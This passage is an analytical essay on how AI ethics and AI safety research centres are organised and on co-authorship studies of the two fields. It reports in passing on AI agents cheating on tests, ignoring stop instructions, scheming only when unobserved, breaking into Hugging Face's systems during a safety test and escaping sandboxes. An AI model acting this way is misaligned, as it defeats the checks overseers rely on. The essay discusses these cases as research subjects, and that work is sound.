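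Ough's account gives the faculty's grievances more space than Sandberg's does. FHI staff used the wrong email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly bill. These are small things, but FHI had grown larger than the faculty that was supposed to manage it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how people would react to its messages.

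The trouble seems to have arisen largely because Bostrom kept his staff away from faculty business so that they could think. By the time they needed allies in the faculty, they had few. None of this shows that long-term research can't survive in a university.

Ough pointed to the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional body in the same faculty, as evidence that a similar organisation could survive there. The institute's listed publications include papers in leading philosophy journals on existential risk and on how to design AI agents that accept being shut down, which counts against the claim that academic incentives rule out such subjects. But the institute closed in July 2025 and did not explain why in its account of its own history, so it is now weaker evidence that such an organisation could survive in the faculty.

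### What CHAI does now

CHAI has stayed closer to its host. It is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and many of its senior members are professors with their own laboratories and students. CHAI's *Our People* lists Michael Cohen, who studies the conditions under which advanced planning agents would escape human control, and Emma Pierson, who uses machine learning to study inequality and healthcare. Ben Plaut aims to find safety methods that he can test on today's systems, where they should also be useful, and that might extend to very advanced AI. The call for posters for CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) was just as broad, covering formal verification and provably beneficial AI as well as AI ethics and societal effects.

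Its largest recent study of a present harm, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether different social media feeds could make Americans less hostile to the other political party. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted posts from Facebook, Reddit and X before they appeared on screen. The extension either left the feed alone or applied one of five new ranking methods, chosen at random for each person. One method replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election and included 9,386 people.

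Across the five methods, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the new feeds undid about two and a half years of growth. The researchers' broader index of hostility changed by 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. They also reported more bad experiences online, and the researchers found no improvement in well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension could not change what people saw in mobile apps, so Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if the platforms themselves adopted such methods, though the experiment could not test this prediction.

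CHAI funded the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, according to the challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the original off-switch paper, was one of the study's many co-authors. So a centre founded because of long-term risk can support a large, careful study of a present harm.

CHAI probably chose to study recommender systems because they can score well by changing what their users want, which makes them a real example of the problem the centre was set up to solve. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published a paper in 2022 on how to estimate and penalise such changes. Harms that look less like misaligned objectives may be a lower priority for a centre like this, although Pierson's research on inequality shows that they aren't excluded.

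### Studying harm with the people it affects

Researchers who want separate centres for present harms point out that damage that has already happened can be studied from evidence. There are records and injured people, and usually somebody who was responsible. Researchers can measure the damage, test a remedy and discover that they were wrong. They also argue that the people affected should help run the research, because they know things that outsiders miss and have the most to lose from a bad remedy. Finally, they argue that research that might embarrass a company should not depend on that company's permission.

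Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she lost her job after a dispute over permission to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. (Google said she had resigned.) The dispute led her to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent institute, a year later. A university post would also have got her away from Google, but universities reward researchers for publishing papers, and the people they study may need something other than a paper. In DAIR's Data Workers' Inquiry, people who label data and moderate content for AI companies investigate their own workplaces.

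Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now inside New York University, and it later became independent. It now concentrates on the power of large technology companies and what governments should do about it. This work is aimed at regulators and campaigners, and a computer science department would probably give it little credit when deciding whom to promote.

One objection is that researchers who study only documented harm will be too late to prevent irreversible harm. Involving the people affected is also harder when they are everybody, including those not yet born. A defender of DAIR might answer that research on behalf of everybody tends to reflect the views of whoever takes part in it.

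CHAI's social media experiment produced plenty of evidence, but the people whose feeds changed had no say in what a better feed would be. Market research firms recruited them, and academics designed or chose all five ranking methods. A centre that combines near-term and long-term work can therefore meet the demand for evidence fairly easily without offering the kind of participation that DAIR was built for.

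The wider argument for studying AI in its social setting does not clearly favour separate centres. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* argues that technical work on AI safety overlooks the social and political conditions that determine how well a system works, and that safety engineering has long taken such conditions into account. If so, a safety centre needs sociologists as much as an ethics centre does.

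### Whether the systems work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) attack long-term research more directly in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They observe that AI products often do not work, because companies build them carelessly, use them in unsuitable places or sell them with false promises. Between 2013 and 2015, for example, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, a fault that people could recognise without a theory of machine values. Raji and colleagues argue that scholars and policymakers too often ask whether a system is ethical or aligned with human values without first asking whether it does its job.

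The argument that AI systems often fail at basic tasks challenges both AI ethics and AI safety. A researcher who asks whether a hiring tool treats men and women equally may be assuming that it can pick good employees at all. Researchers who fear losing control of AI must assume much more, because the system they have in mind can pursue a goal through many steps and overcome people's attempts to stop it. According to this argument, it is strange to devote whole centres to AI systems that pursue their goals too effectively if companies can't reliably get a fraud detector to detect fraud.

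The functionality argument is a much weaker reason to dismiss loss of control in 2026 than it was in 2022. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) describes new mathematical results that OpenAI has produced, with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI models were also capable enough to break into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. An agent doesn't need to be good at everything to be dangerous. One that makes mistakes about the news could still do a lot of damage if it is excellent at hacking.

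The argument remains almost as good a reason as ever to check products before trusting them. The NewsBench test found that chatbots still get facts wrong. More than 3,360 people, including the mathematician Terence Tao, have signed a declaration released in June 2026 warning that AI systems produce plausible but unreliable arguments. OpenAI responded by taking responsibility for its results and publishing a machine-checkable version of each proof. That works well for mathematics, but no program can certify in the same way that a hiring tool has picked the right applicant. Progress at the leading companies also does not fix the older, simpler systems that employers and governments already use.

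Reward hacking is hard to place if one centre studies failure and another studies excessive competence. A coding agent that cheats on its tests has failed its user, but it needed some skill to cheat. The same experiment could serve both Raji and colleagues, who would have reason to study the agent as a product that doesn't work, and CHAI, which would have reason to study it as a machine with the wrong objective.

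### Whose philosophy sets the priorities

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideas behind long-term research as well as to its assumptions about technology. In a 2024 paper presented in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with very broad abilities. They attribute this goal to a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance humans, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that some of its prejudices survive in them.

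Their argument also rests on the premise that engineers can test a system only if they know what it is supposed to do. They know this for a system built for a defined task, but not for a system meant to do anything, so nobody can properly show that such a system is safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build well-defined systems and stop treating safe AGI as a sensible goal. If they are right, a centre that takes longtermist money to make AGI safe starts from the same mistake as its donors.

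The historical part of the critique was easy to apply to FHI. Bostrom had been a transhumanist since the 1990s, and one donor, Elon Musk, has called longtermism a close match to his own philosophy. Torres found the 1996 email and, Cherwell reports, called the institute's work "eugenics on steroids".

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything about Silicon Valley. A simpler objection is that the history of an idea does not settle whether it is true. People with bad motives can still notice a real danger. The label also groups people who want to build AGI quickly with people who think building it could be a disaster. Russell, whose centre depends on donors concerned about advanced AI, signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development.

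By 2026, AI agents already cheat and sometimes ignore instructions to stop, so people can worry about loss of control without caring much about the distant future. This makes the philosophy of early donors less important to the argument. The premise about testing has held up better. Several organisations now test general-purpose models, but cheating rates vary from test to test, and no list of scenarios covers everything people will use the models for.

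A narrower complaint about donors holds even if their philosophy is correct. When a few people provide most of a field's money, their errors spread through the whole field, and the public cannot vote the donors out. But this applies to any small group of donors. DAIR began with grants from large American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, which have their own priorities. The complaint supports having a wider range of funders more than it supports having two separate sets of centres.

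In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that the prevailing technical agenda is inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach can limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. Their argument differs from that of Gebru and Torres, with whom they are sometimes grouped as critics of AI safety. Lazar's criticism led him to help organise a meeting at Stanford in November 2023 that brought AI safety researchers together with specialists in fairness and accountability, as described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

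### What a specialised centre gains and loses

The clearest benefit of a centre with one purpose is that its members can study a hard question in depth for years without having to keep explaining why it matters. A clear purpose also attracts people who care about the work, as FHI found, and long-term funding lets a centre offer them jobs. Open Philanthropy expected its five-year commitment to make recruitment easier for Russell.

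But a centre can have its own purpose and money and still lack the power to hire. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, because the Faculty of Philosophy controlled appointments. A large part of FHI's biggest grant went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to hire and then stopped hiring altogether.

Specialised centres also tend to depend on one funder. Until 2016 FHI received about 60% of its money from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, and the rest from a reinsurance company and private donors. Open Philanthropy later became its most important supporter. CHAI was in a similar position from the start, since Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. When a funder loses interest, a centre for a single unfashionable problem may have nobody else to ask, unlike one with a broad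 programme.

A centre that is independent of a university avoids interference from a faculty. FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and has done well as a separate organisation. DAIR and AI Now can also hire without a faculty's approval. But none of the three can award doctorates, and they have no permanent professors to keep the work going if grants run out.

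Isolation is the loss that centres staying inside universities can do most to prevent. CHAI's professors teach and supervise in the departments around them, so their colleagues have reasons to care what happens to the centre. Sandberg advises anyone who wants to start another FHI to protect researchers from bureaucracy as far as possible, but also to pay attention to the institution's politics and find friendly people inside it who can explain the centre and the institution to each other.

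## The case for doing both in one centre

Researchers who study AI's present harms may never talk to those at the same university who study long-term safety. People who want both kinds of work in one centre have two different reasons. Some think the problems are connected, because how people deal with chatbots and hiring tools now will affect what happens when AI systems are far more capable. Others think AI safety is a single engineering discipline, like aircraft safety, and that it makes little sense to divide it by when the harms occur.

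These beliefs lead to centres with different staff. Someone who thinks the problems are connected will want lawyers, historians and forecasters who read each other's work, while someone who sees safety as engineering will want people who are very good at particular techniques, even if they have never thought about the distant future.

### How present problems connect to later ones

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two sets of concerns are connected. Researchers who worry about the long term should pay attention to present-day work, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could shape what happens much later. Researchers who study privacy or bias could use long-term researchers' forecasting and their planning for events that may never happen.

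A government might require AI companies to report accidents because chatbots are harming people now. If the rule works, the regulator will have trained staff and be used to getting answers from companies by the time a much more dangerous system fails. If it works badly, companies will have become used to not reporting accidents. Forecasts of future AI can also help work on present harms. An auditor of hiring tools would want to know whether agents will soon run the whole recruitment process, since a method that checks one score at a time might then be useless.

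Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, tried to explain why the two camps quarrel. Many of the people Baum calls "futurists" start from the idea that all lives count equally, including future ones, and then look for whatever might affect the most people. Baum finds it ironic that belief in equality makes people object to racial bias but can also lead them to ignore it if they think it will make little difference to the distant future. The "presentists" often avoid long-term AI because nobody can test claims about it, and because AI researchers fear that speculating will make them less respectable.

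Baum would rather divide researchers into those who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who develop it to benefit society. The second group could then cooperate whatever timescale they have in mind. They could persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, and they could work on technical problems that matter for any AI system. Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about preventing accidents. Dario Amodei, a co-author, said the problems were relevant to both near-term and long-term AI. Researchers in the second group could also help governments hire people who understand AI and write laws general enough to still apply when the technology changes.

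Baum expected that researchers who learned to care about the effects of current AI would still care when more advanced AI arrived. Some of that AI now exists, so the prediction is becoming testable. Baum's evidence for it was an analogy with the lasting norms against slavery, racism and sexism, but professional norms may be weaker than those, especially when companies pay people well to ignore them.

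Baum recommends emphasising near-term issues partly because they appeal to more AI researchers, some of whom may later come to care about the long term. A researcher who studies racial bias could reasonably dislike having the subject used to draw people into somebody else's. This kind of cooperation also covers only the work that both camps already want, and a centre has to fund other work too.

### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

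Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask the camps to agree on even less. They borrow an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They credit such agreements with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. The idea suits a dispute that is unlikely to be resolved soon but involves a practical problem that can't wait.

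AI-made disinformation is one of their examples. Two researchers might support a law requiring labels on political adverts made with AI, but for different reasons. One is worried that fake adverts are deceiving voters in this year's election. The other thinks a society that can't agree on basic facts will be bad at handling dangerous AI in twenty years. They can draft the law together without discussing how much future generations matter.

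The two researchers may disagree over an amendment. If legislators also wanted to stop companies from publishing powerful models that anyone can modify, the second researcher might welcome this, but the first might object that it would leave a few large companies in charge. Stix and Maas admit that people who agree on a policy without discussing their reasons may not know where their agreement ends. They also worry that agreeing quickly on one policy could end a discussion early that would have led both sides to a better policy.

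Stix and Maas also warn against vague agreements. Two camps might agree that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" without committing anyone to anything. Stix and Maas want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

Stix and Maas support their case with history. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile systems remained in close agreement on concrete goals, and their influence helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled very publicly in 2003 about what the technology could do, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to influence policy as a result. A handful of cases can't show that unity made the difference, and the treaty also depended on two superpowers wanting it.

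None of this requires a joint centre. Stix and Maas say the communities should not merge completely, and they regard variety as generally good for a field. One of their examples is the campaign for rules on military AI, in which activists, lawyers and institutions with different concerns have worked together for years while remaining in separate organisations. A joint centre might still have an advantage, because people who argue with each other every week will probably find out where they disagree before legislators do.

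### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that present harms could grow into an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse that humanity never recovers from. In the familiar scenario, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, a very capable system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe fairly suddenly. In the accumulative scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each weaken society a little and make one another worse, until society collapses under a shock that a healthier one would have survived.

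Years of fake videos might leave people unwilling to believe anything official. If attackers then used AI to shut down part of the electricity grid, people might mistake the government's emergency instructions for another fake. Neither problem would be fatal alone. Stix and Maas make the related point that near-term problems can affect how vulnerable society is to the dangers of advanced AI.

If Kasirzadeh is right, a laboratory that studies disinformation is already working on existential risk, and there seems to be little reason to put a centre for existential risk somewhere else. But the argument depends on harms building up faster than societies recover from them, and people do adapt by learning to distrust certain videos and repairing electricity grids. Nobody has measured how strongly the different harms reinforce each other, so accumulative risk, much like decisive risk, is a serious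 possibility with an unknown probability.

The idea that present harms could add up to a collapse also gives a director little help in choosing projects, since almost any harm could contribute something. Some harms matter even if they contribute nothing. People can object to a hiring tool that marks women down without a theory about the end of civilisation. Such a theory might even make research on discrimination harder to fund, if funders began to ask how each study would reduce the risk of collapse.

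### Three centres in Cambridge

The best-known attempt to bring connected problems together is at Cambridge, which combined three existing centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity in November 2023. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence work on topics ranging from discrimination to theories of mind. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI builds systems, including software to help people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. The institute's first director, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, was Stephen Cave, co-author of the 2019 paper on connections.

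The centres share a floor of a building in Mill Lane, an institute manager and some leadership. The Institute for Technology and Humanity also planned research on the lessons of Covid-19, the misuse of generative AI and AI that deals with emotions. But at its launch it described itself as an "umbrella structure" under which the centres would continue in their own areas and collaborate where opportunities arose. Each still runs its own master's degree, CSER in global risk and resilience and the Leverhulme Centre in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, so students have to choose between the subjects when they apply. Enquiries about visiting also go to the separate centres, according to the institute's contact page.

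The best evidence that the two Cambridge centres collaborate comes from their funding history and a joint programme, rather than from their shared building. According to the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge developed the proposal for the Leverhulme Centre's original grant, awarded in 2015, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of CSER. So the two centres had close ties eight years before they had a common institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cave's co-author, also leads AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that belongs to both centres.

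According to the University of Cambridge, the programme studies which developments in AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects, recommends ways to reduce the risks today, and works with governments and companies to put them into practice. The two centres do collaborate on this work, and it follows the 2019 paper's advice about using present policy to influence the long term. But the collaboration involves the Leverhulme Centre's long-term research, so somebody there who studies discrimination could easily have nothing to do with it.

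Dorian Peters, an associate director of the Leverhulme Centre, said at the launch that it was the most genuinely interdisciplinary place she had worked, and hoped the institute could model "productive pluralism". That is encouraging, but people tend to speak well of their employer in its announcements. An example of a CSER researcher dropping or changing a project after talking to someone who studies injustice would be more convincing. Without one, the arrangement looks much like separate groups working side by side, with one strong link between them.

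### Safety as a single discipline

Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the fullest case for treating safety as one discipline, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that equating AI safety with existential risk may make researchers who don't share that concern feel excluded, give the public a mistaken idea of the field, and lead people who doubt the predictions to resist sensible safety measures. They reviewed the research to see whether it justified equating the two.

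Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers about AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to mention a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search, which they completed on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers. Following references from 11 influential papers produced another 117. After reading the titles and abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed.

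They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The table lists them from the most common to the least.

| Type of risk | What goes wrong | Example of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Corrupted or unusual data causes errors | Testing image classifiers on damaged pictures |
| Lack of monitoring | People can't tell what a system is doing or why | Checking whether explanations of a classifier reflect how it works |
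| System misspecification | Developers get the requirements wrong or can't update the system | Removing somebody's data from a trained model |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from what people want | Training language models with human feedback |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent does damage while learning by trial and error | Measuring how safely agents learn in simulations |
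| Adversarial attacks | Somebody tampers with inputs or training data | Training models on deliberately misleading examples |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training | Helping a model to cope with a new kind of data |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent resists correction or tampers with its own reward | Mathematical work on agents that accept correction |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Much more of the research deals with ordinary failures, and the most common approach was to develop and test an algorithm. They see this work as a continuation of older safety engineering. Making a classifier cope with bad data resembles making an aircraft reliable, and defending it against tampering resembles cybersecurity. They conclude that existential risk is one part of a broad field, and say they do not mean to belittle research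 on it.

The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research has nothing to do with the end of the world, but much weaker evidence of how large a share that is. It included preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) only through the references. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this leaves out important work, and that they also omitted the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some safety researchers do much of their arguing. Research on loss of control is especially likely to appear in preprints or on these forums, so the review probably understates how much of it there is.

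The search terms also matter. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, which may help explain why noise and outliers came first. The tests of agents that cheat or ignore a stop message came after the cut-off date, so a new search would probably find more papers for the bottom row of the table, and more experiments among them.

A more important gap for anyone planning a joint centre is that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not search for "bias", "fairness" or "discrimination". They also excluded papers whose lessons applied only to one particular use of AI, which could rule out a study of how one benefits office wrongly accused its clients of fraud. AI ethics researchers write many papers like that. So although the review shows that AI safety is a broad field, it can't show that safety and ethics are the same field.

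### Centres built around techniques

The Stanford Center for AI Safety organises its research much as an engineer might, by technique, with areas such as formal methods, learning and control, and transparency. Formal methods are ways of proving mathematically that a system will always, or never, do a certain thing. In 2017 two of the centre's leaders, Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, worked with colleagues on Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about small neural networks meant to tell unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

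The problem Reluplex addresses is both near-term and long-term. Aircraft can collide today, and people will also want to know whether a far more capable system could ever give a dangerous instruction. But that system may be much larger. Each of the collision-avoidance networks had 300 artificial neurons, while large language models have billions of adjustable values, so a proof technique that works on one may be no help with the other. A centre organised by technique can avoid arguing about whether work is near-term or long-term, but it still has to decide whether to improve a method for the systems it already suits or try to extend it to others.

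Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, a partnership with UL Research Institutes, has a different engineering background. UL's history goes back to an 1890s laboratory that tested electrical equipment. The centre looks for causes of harm in a system's data, its algorithms and the way people use it.

This approach suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a fraud detector that accuses the wrong people. It suits scheming less well, because product testers don't usually have to worry that a product is behaving well only for the test. Treating safety as one discipline can therefore mean relying on the methods that discipline already has, so that the definition of safety includes long-term risk but hardly anyone works on it.

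### New York's 80 researchers

In January 2026, New York State announced a larger AI research centre at Binghamton, a public university, with $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul launched it in November as the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, with more than 80 researchers from around the state. They will test advanced AI systems independently, study their risks and advise public officials.

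The centre's four areas of work are safety and security, transparency and interpretability, repeatable science, and "values alignment". Most of the Binghamton research listed in Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* concerns present problems. Jeremy Blackburn studies hate speech and cyberbullying, Thi Tran is working on ways to reduce misinformation on social media, and Yu Chen is developing technology to detect AI-generated content. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia lead the centre on an interim basis. In CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, however, Morrisett talks about using formal methods to stop agents from escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them.

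Formal methods may be more practical for sandboxes than for language models, because engineers could prove things about the sandbox without having to prove anything about the agent inside. Such proofs would be useful for today's coding agents and for more dangerous ones later. This is the kind of work that people who see safety as engineering have in mind, though it has very little to do with hate speech.

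The 80 researchers will stay at their own universities rather than share a building, and will use computers provided by Empire AI, a state partnership, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026). This need not be a weakness. If an interpretability specialist in one city and a misinformation researcher in another have to test the same model and write one report, they may collaborate more than neighbours in Cambridge who run separate degrees. But if each uses the computers only for existing projects, the centre will do little more than supply computing power and keep researchers in touch. The centre planned its first summit for the week of its launch, so there are no results yet to judge it by.

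Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which may push its work towards present harms. Researchers can still test whether a chatbot on sale spreads falsehoods, but it is harder for them to study dangerous new abilities, which appear first in unreleased models. The RAISE Act, a state law, will soon require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but Engadget notes that it won't give researchers access to unreleased models.

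### What breadth costs

New York can be broad because it has 80 people. In a centre with four professors and a dozen students, if two professors work on formal methods and two interview people who have lost benefits, everyone has few colleagues who can find the mistakes in a draft. Students may learn enough of each subject to follow a seminar but not enough to do original work in either. Cambridge has avoided this by letting its centres remain separate, but that also limits how much they can mix. A centre with a small budget probably can't have both full depth and full mixing.

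Organising by technique protects expertise better, because a specialist in robustness can stay a specialist while working on both hiring tools and agents. But such a specialist may lack knowledge of the places where people use these systems. Michigan's automated fraud accusations harmed people through a government office that had the power to demand money from them. A better classifier would have helped, and so would somebody who knew how the office worked and what happened to people who appealed.

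The word "safety" can also become too broad to be useful. In Canada it already covers a suicide filter for chatbots, and in New York it covers both cyberbullying and agents that break out of sandboxes. A centre that defines safety this broadly could stop working on loss of control, or on discrimination, without changing its name or mission statement, and funders and students might not notice for years.

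Other branches of safety engineering can use a broad name because their engineers are specific about the hazards they work on. An aviation engineer says which part might fail, how likely that is and who would get hurt. AI centres could do the same, and say in their annual reports how many people work on each hazard. This would take almost no effort, and it resembles Stix and Maas's advice to agree on named tests and avoid lofty language.

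Treating AI safety as a single engineering discipline would not deal with harms that occur when a system works as intended. A face-recognition system that correctly identifies every person at a protest is reliable, robust and does what the police want. Engineers can make it more accurate, but the people at the protest may want it switched off. Surveillance is also one of the harms in Kasirzadeh's accumulative account of existential risk, so even someone concerned mainly with existential risk has a reason to want political scientists and lawyers in the centre. The case for having them work with engineers has to rest on the connections between present harms and long-term risks, because the engineering view gives them very little to do.

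## How separate the two research communities are

A joint centre's work is easier if AI ethics and AI safety researchers already collaborate. Two pairs of researchers have studied whether they do. One pair looked at who writes papers together, and the other checked whether papers in each field discuss the other field. Both reported a wide gap, though their figures are easy to misread.

### Who writes papers with whom

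Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine are general conferences on machine learning or language processing. The other three are FAccT and AIES, the main ethics venues, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

To find the relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up a list of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and another of 102 ethics terms, such as "predictive policing". In a trial, the safety list matched 41% of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list 56%. So they had a language model read the title and abstract of every match and reject papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

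Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the number of terms it matched from both lists. A paper that mentions reward hacking, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and gender bias scores two thirds. There were 2,874 papers with a score of 1 ("pure safety"), 2,959 with a score of 0 ("pure ethics") and only 609 in between ("mixed"). They also scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

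They then built a co-authorship network, which links two people if they have written a paper together. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, because the full network was too sparse to analyse.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that are between researchers in the same field. Suppose a network has 100 collaborations, with 47 between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each. Homophily is 83%, because 83 of the collaborations stay within a field. Of the 64 that involve a safety researcher, 47 (73%) stay within safety. Of the 53 that involve an ethics researcher, 36 (68%) stay within ethics.

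The real network had almost exactly the same proportions as the example, with homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If the people in the example had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the links would have been within a single field. So researchers tend to write with others who work on similar things.

### What the 83% leaves out

The example has only two kinds of researcher and reproduces all three published percentages, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller also counted only two kinds. But they classify 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) as mixed.

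Roytburg and Miller presumably put each mixed author, whose papers match both ethics and safety terms, into the camp those papers leaned towards, although their description of the method has no such step. They can't have just dropped the mixed authors, because about 17% of the co-authorship links join the two camps. Under the scoring rule, a pure safety author has no papers that match an ethics term, and a pure ethics author has none that match a safety term. Every paper in the collection matches at least one term, so two such authors can't have written one together. Roytburg and Miller have put their code online, so somebody could check how they assigned the mixed authors.

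If this is right, most collaborations are between people who lean the same way, many of whom have published something that touches on both fields. The usual reading of the 83% would then be wrong, including Roytburg and Miller's description of these as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

The 51% figure is also easy to overinterpret. About 9% of authors with one paper in the collection are mixed, and the share rises among people with more papers partly because they have more chances to use a term from the other list. If each paper had a 9.5% chance of being mixed, someone who wrote ten would have a 63% chance of becoming a mixed author without intending to work across fields. The safety list also includes terms as general as "testing" and "validation", so a study of bias in hiring could become mixed by mentioning either. The share of people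 who seriously work in both fields is probably well below half, but nobody can work it out from these labels.

The scoring also builds some homophily into the network. When two people write a paper together, its terms count towards both of their scores, which makes them look more alike. Two students who wrote all their papers together will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their results by shuffling the labels at random among the authors, but shuffling removes both the built-in similarity and the real similarity, so the test cannot separate the two. A fairer test would label each author in a linked pair using only the papers the two did not write together.

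Large teams also have a lot of influence. A paper by two people creates one link, while a paper by twenty creates 190 if all of them are in the network. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of 200 safety papers, reduces this effect by making each link weaker as the number of authors grows.

Finally, the 83% figure has no obvious baseline. Heart surgeons also write papers mostly with other heart surgeons, and few people would see that as a schism. Repeating the calculation for two neighbouring fields without a known rift, such as computer vision and language processing, would show whether ethics and safety are unusually far apart.

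### Chains of co-authors

Roytburg and Miller also measured how easily researchers could reach each other through chains of co-authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben has written with Chloe, Ana can reach Chloe in two steps. They found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other within five steps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels in the same network, the figure was 21.5%. They concluded that something in the structure of the two fields impedes collaboration.

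Their appendix gives the results for every kind of pair:

| Steps allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics researcher is more likely to reach a safety researcher within five steps than to reach another ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller compare the 16.9% for cross-field pairs with the average for pairs within a field, 19.3%, which hides this. Pairs of ethics researchers also fall further below the shuffled figure than cross-field pairs do. If such a shortfall means that something is impeding collaboration, then something must also be impeding ethics researchers from working with each other.

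A simpler explanation is that AI ethics is a loosely connected field. It draws on law, philosophy and sociology, where people often write alone or in small groups, while safety researchers may have larger teams. The three-step results are better evidence of separation, because cross-field pairs are the rarest at that distance. People's immediate circles seem to be mostly within their own field. But by seven steps, cross-field pairs differ from the within-field average by only one percentage point, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

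### Whether everything depends on a few people

The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This suggests that contact between the two communities could weaken if a few of these people retired.

However, the top 1% of authors also carry 52.9% of these paths when the labels are shuffled, because well-connected people lie on many of the routes through almost any network. The real division between the fields adds only about five percentage points. For the top 5%, the figures are 88.1% with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones.

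Roytburg and Miller then removed the 100 best-connected authors, and the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero. This was almost inevitable, because those 100 presumably included all 46 people in the top 1%. The share also fell to zero in the shuffled network and when they rewired the links at random. The result therefore does not support the newsletter writer bradleclerc's conclusion, in *Closing the Gap*, that connectivity between the communities drops to zero without those people.

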